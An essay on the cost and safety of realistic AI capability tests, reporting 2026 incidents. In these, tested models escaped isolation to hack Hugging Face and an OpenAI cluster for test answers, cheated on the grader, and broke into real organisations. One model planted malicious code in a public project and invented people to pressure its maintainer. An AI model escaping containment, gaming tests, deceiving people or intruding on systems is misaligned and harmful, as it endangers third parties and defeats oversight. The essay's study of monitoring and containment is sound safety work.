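Some realistic test materials are expensive to buy. In July 2026, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described an example to Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with just 20 of them would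 cost $1 million to $2 million. Each flaw would also lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it, but keeping it secret would leave the software's users exposed.

One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would save money but put other people's systems at risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

A realistic test of a dangerous capability needs a capable model, few safeguards and a lifelike environment. Each of these also makes any accident worse. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. To estimate the most the models could do, OpenAI reduced their refusals and left off the filters that block risky hacking in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The environment gave the models no direct internet access,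 but they got out of it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face detected the attack before it knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

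OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by then the models had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. An internal research model that the company never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller part.

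The design of the test contributed to the accident. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The models rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check their method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. Anyone who saw only the scores would have mistaken the cheating for skill at the assigned tasks.

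In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The setup suited to measuring the models' capabilities was therefore a poor guide to how they would behave for customers.

OpenAI could have monitored these tests without lowering the scores. It already had automated monitors reading the reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't use them here. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour during the investigation. Unlike a filter that blocks hacking, which would defeat the purpose of a hacking test, a monitor doesn't restrict the model until someone has to stop it. The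 main risk to the measurement is that a model may act differently if it knows about the monitor.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it covers. That would add about $12,000 to the $60,000 in the example at the start of this section.

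Delays probably hurt OpenAI more. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August many tests and training runs were still waiting for stronger isolation. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by October the company had stopped giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards as of November, and *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models with tools.

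### Two more accidents

AISI's accident the same month did not involve an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools and do what a capable human attacker could. It had also turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

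AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring caught the activity, but nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. Open access also damaged the measurement because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

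After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had supplied the test environment. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

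The false statement in the prompt made the test less faithful and more dangerous. An attacker knows the target is real, but these models at first had good reason to think theirs was not. One, an internal research model, stopped when it realised it had attacked a real company, but Opus 4.7 carried on after similar realisations.

Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator who makes 6,000 runs has about a 23 percent chance of at least one break-in (1 − (1 − 1/23,500)⁶⁰⁰⁰). The true risk is less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, since four of the six runs used the same faulty scenario. Even so, making more runs to get a precise score also creates more chances for a rare accident. On 4 August, the day AISI published its findings, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported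 that a second independent tester had disclosed similar attempts.

### Legal and ethical limits

Evaluators can't avoid the problem by deliberately choosing a real target. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, so professional security testers get the owner's permission first. One company's permission doesn't cover the systems of its suppliers or of other customers of the same cloud service, and an agent looking for the easiest route may enter them anyway.

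The law is less clear when a model breaks in without anyone intending it to, because both laws depend on a person's knowledge or intention. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but it was unclear at the time whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. A test can also break a private contract. GitHub, which hosts the software project that Mythos 5 targeted, confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

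Consent raises a similar problem. Volunteers can accept risks to themselves, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not consented. Asking people beforehand would make a test of deception less realistic, because they would be on their guard. Evaluators could reduce this effect by recruiting volunteers who agree to receive a fake message at an unknown time in the next six months.

In biology, a fully realistic trial would be indefensible even if it were legal. If the AI system helped, the trial would have taught novices to make a dangerous virus, and nobody could take that knowledge back. A laboratory accident could also infect people outside the study. Many countries restrict who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, and no responsible laboratory would give them to novices.

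### Safer tests and what they leave out

**Isolated replicas.** Testing a model in an isolated copy of a network protects everyone else, provided that the isolation holds. But the model loses the documentation, software and online services that an attacker could use, so its score may be too low. Evaluators can restore some of these by supplying offline copies. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an offline environment of this kind for training and testing. Isolation can also remove one cause of scores that are too high, because the model can't look up the answers online.

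As a compromise, AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and now requires evaluators to justify internet access, which used to be the default. Anthropic suggests telling the model exactly which systems it may attack, which is much easier. A real criminal would not give this instruction, but for most tasks it should make the test only slightly less realistic. However, it works only if the model obeys, and AISI warns that containment should not depend on the model's obedience.

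In biology trials, volunteers can work with a harmless organism that requires similar techniques to the dangerous one. The trial then doesn't test whether they could obtain restricted materials or solve any special problems of growing the dangerous organism. It could also overstate how much a model would help with that organism, because scientists have published more about common laboratory organisms and the model's training data may cover them better. In cybersecurity, evaluators can use flaws that software makers have already fixed. These are free, but the model's training data may include descriptions of them. Evaluators can avoid that problem by planting new flaws, but these may be easier to find than natural ones.

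AISI's tiered scheme from 2024 uses cheap screening tests to decide which versions need costly full tests. Suppose that a developer produces 20 versions a year, a screening test costs $1,000 and a full test costs $60,000. Fully testing every version costs $1.2 million. If the developer screens all 20 and fully tests only the five that the screening doesn't clear, the total is $320,000, but the developer never tests the other 15 on a realistic task. If four of the 20 are dangerous and the screening test has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each, there is a 34 percent chance that it misses at least one (1 − 0.9⁴).

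The developer can look for dangerous versions that the screening test missed by fully testing a few of the cleared versions, chosen at random. Three such tests would add $180,000, but if the screening test had missed one dangerous version, they would have only a 20 percent chance of including it. Over several years, the results would give a useful estimate of how often the screening test fails.

Screening also limits the danger, because fewer models run in a lifelike environment with their safeguards off. But those that do will be the most capable ones, so their tests need the strongest containment, and evaluators have to choose it before the tests show what a model can do. One reasonable approach is to begin with a sealed environment, a small budget and live monitoring, and to relax one restriction at a time if the results allow it. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research,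 as arguing that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, developers need evidence that a test is safe before they run it.

A limited, monitored release, in which a small group uses the model for real work, keeps the real tasks, tools and length of use that other methods lose, but not the real range of users. Staff and trusted partners seldom behave like criminals, and a release with safeguards on reveals little about what the model could do without them. The results also depend on how reviewers judge each incident. OpenAI gave a low severity rating to its long-running model's unjustified and unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines. That may be a minor incident at a research company, but a hospital would probably rate it as more severe.
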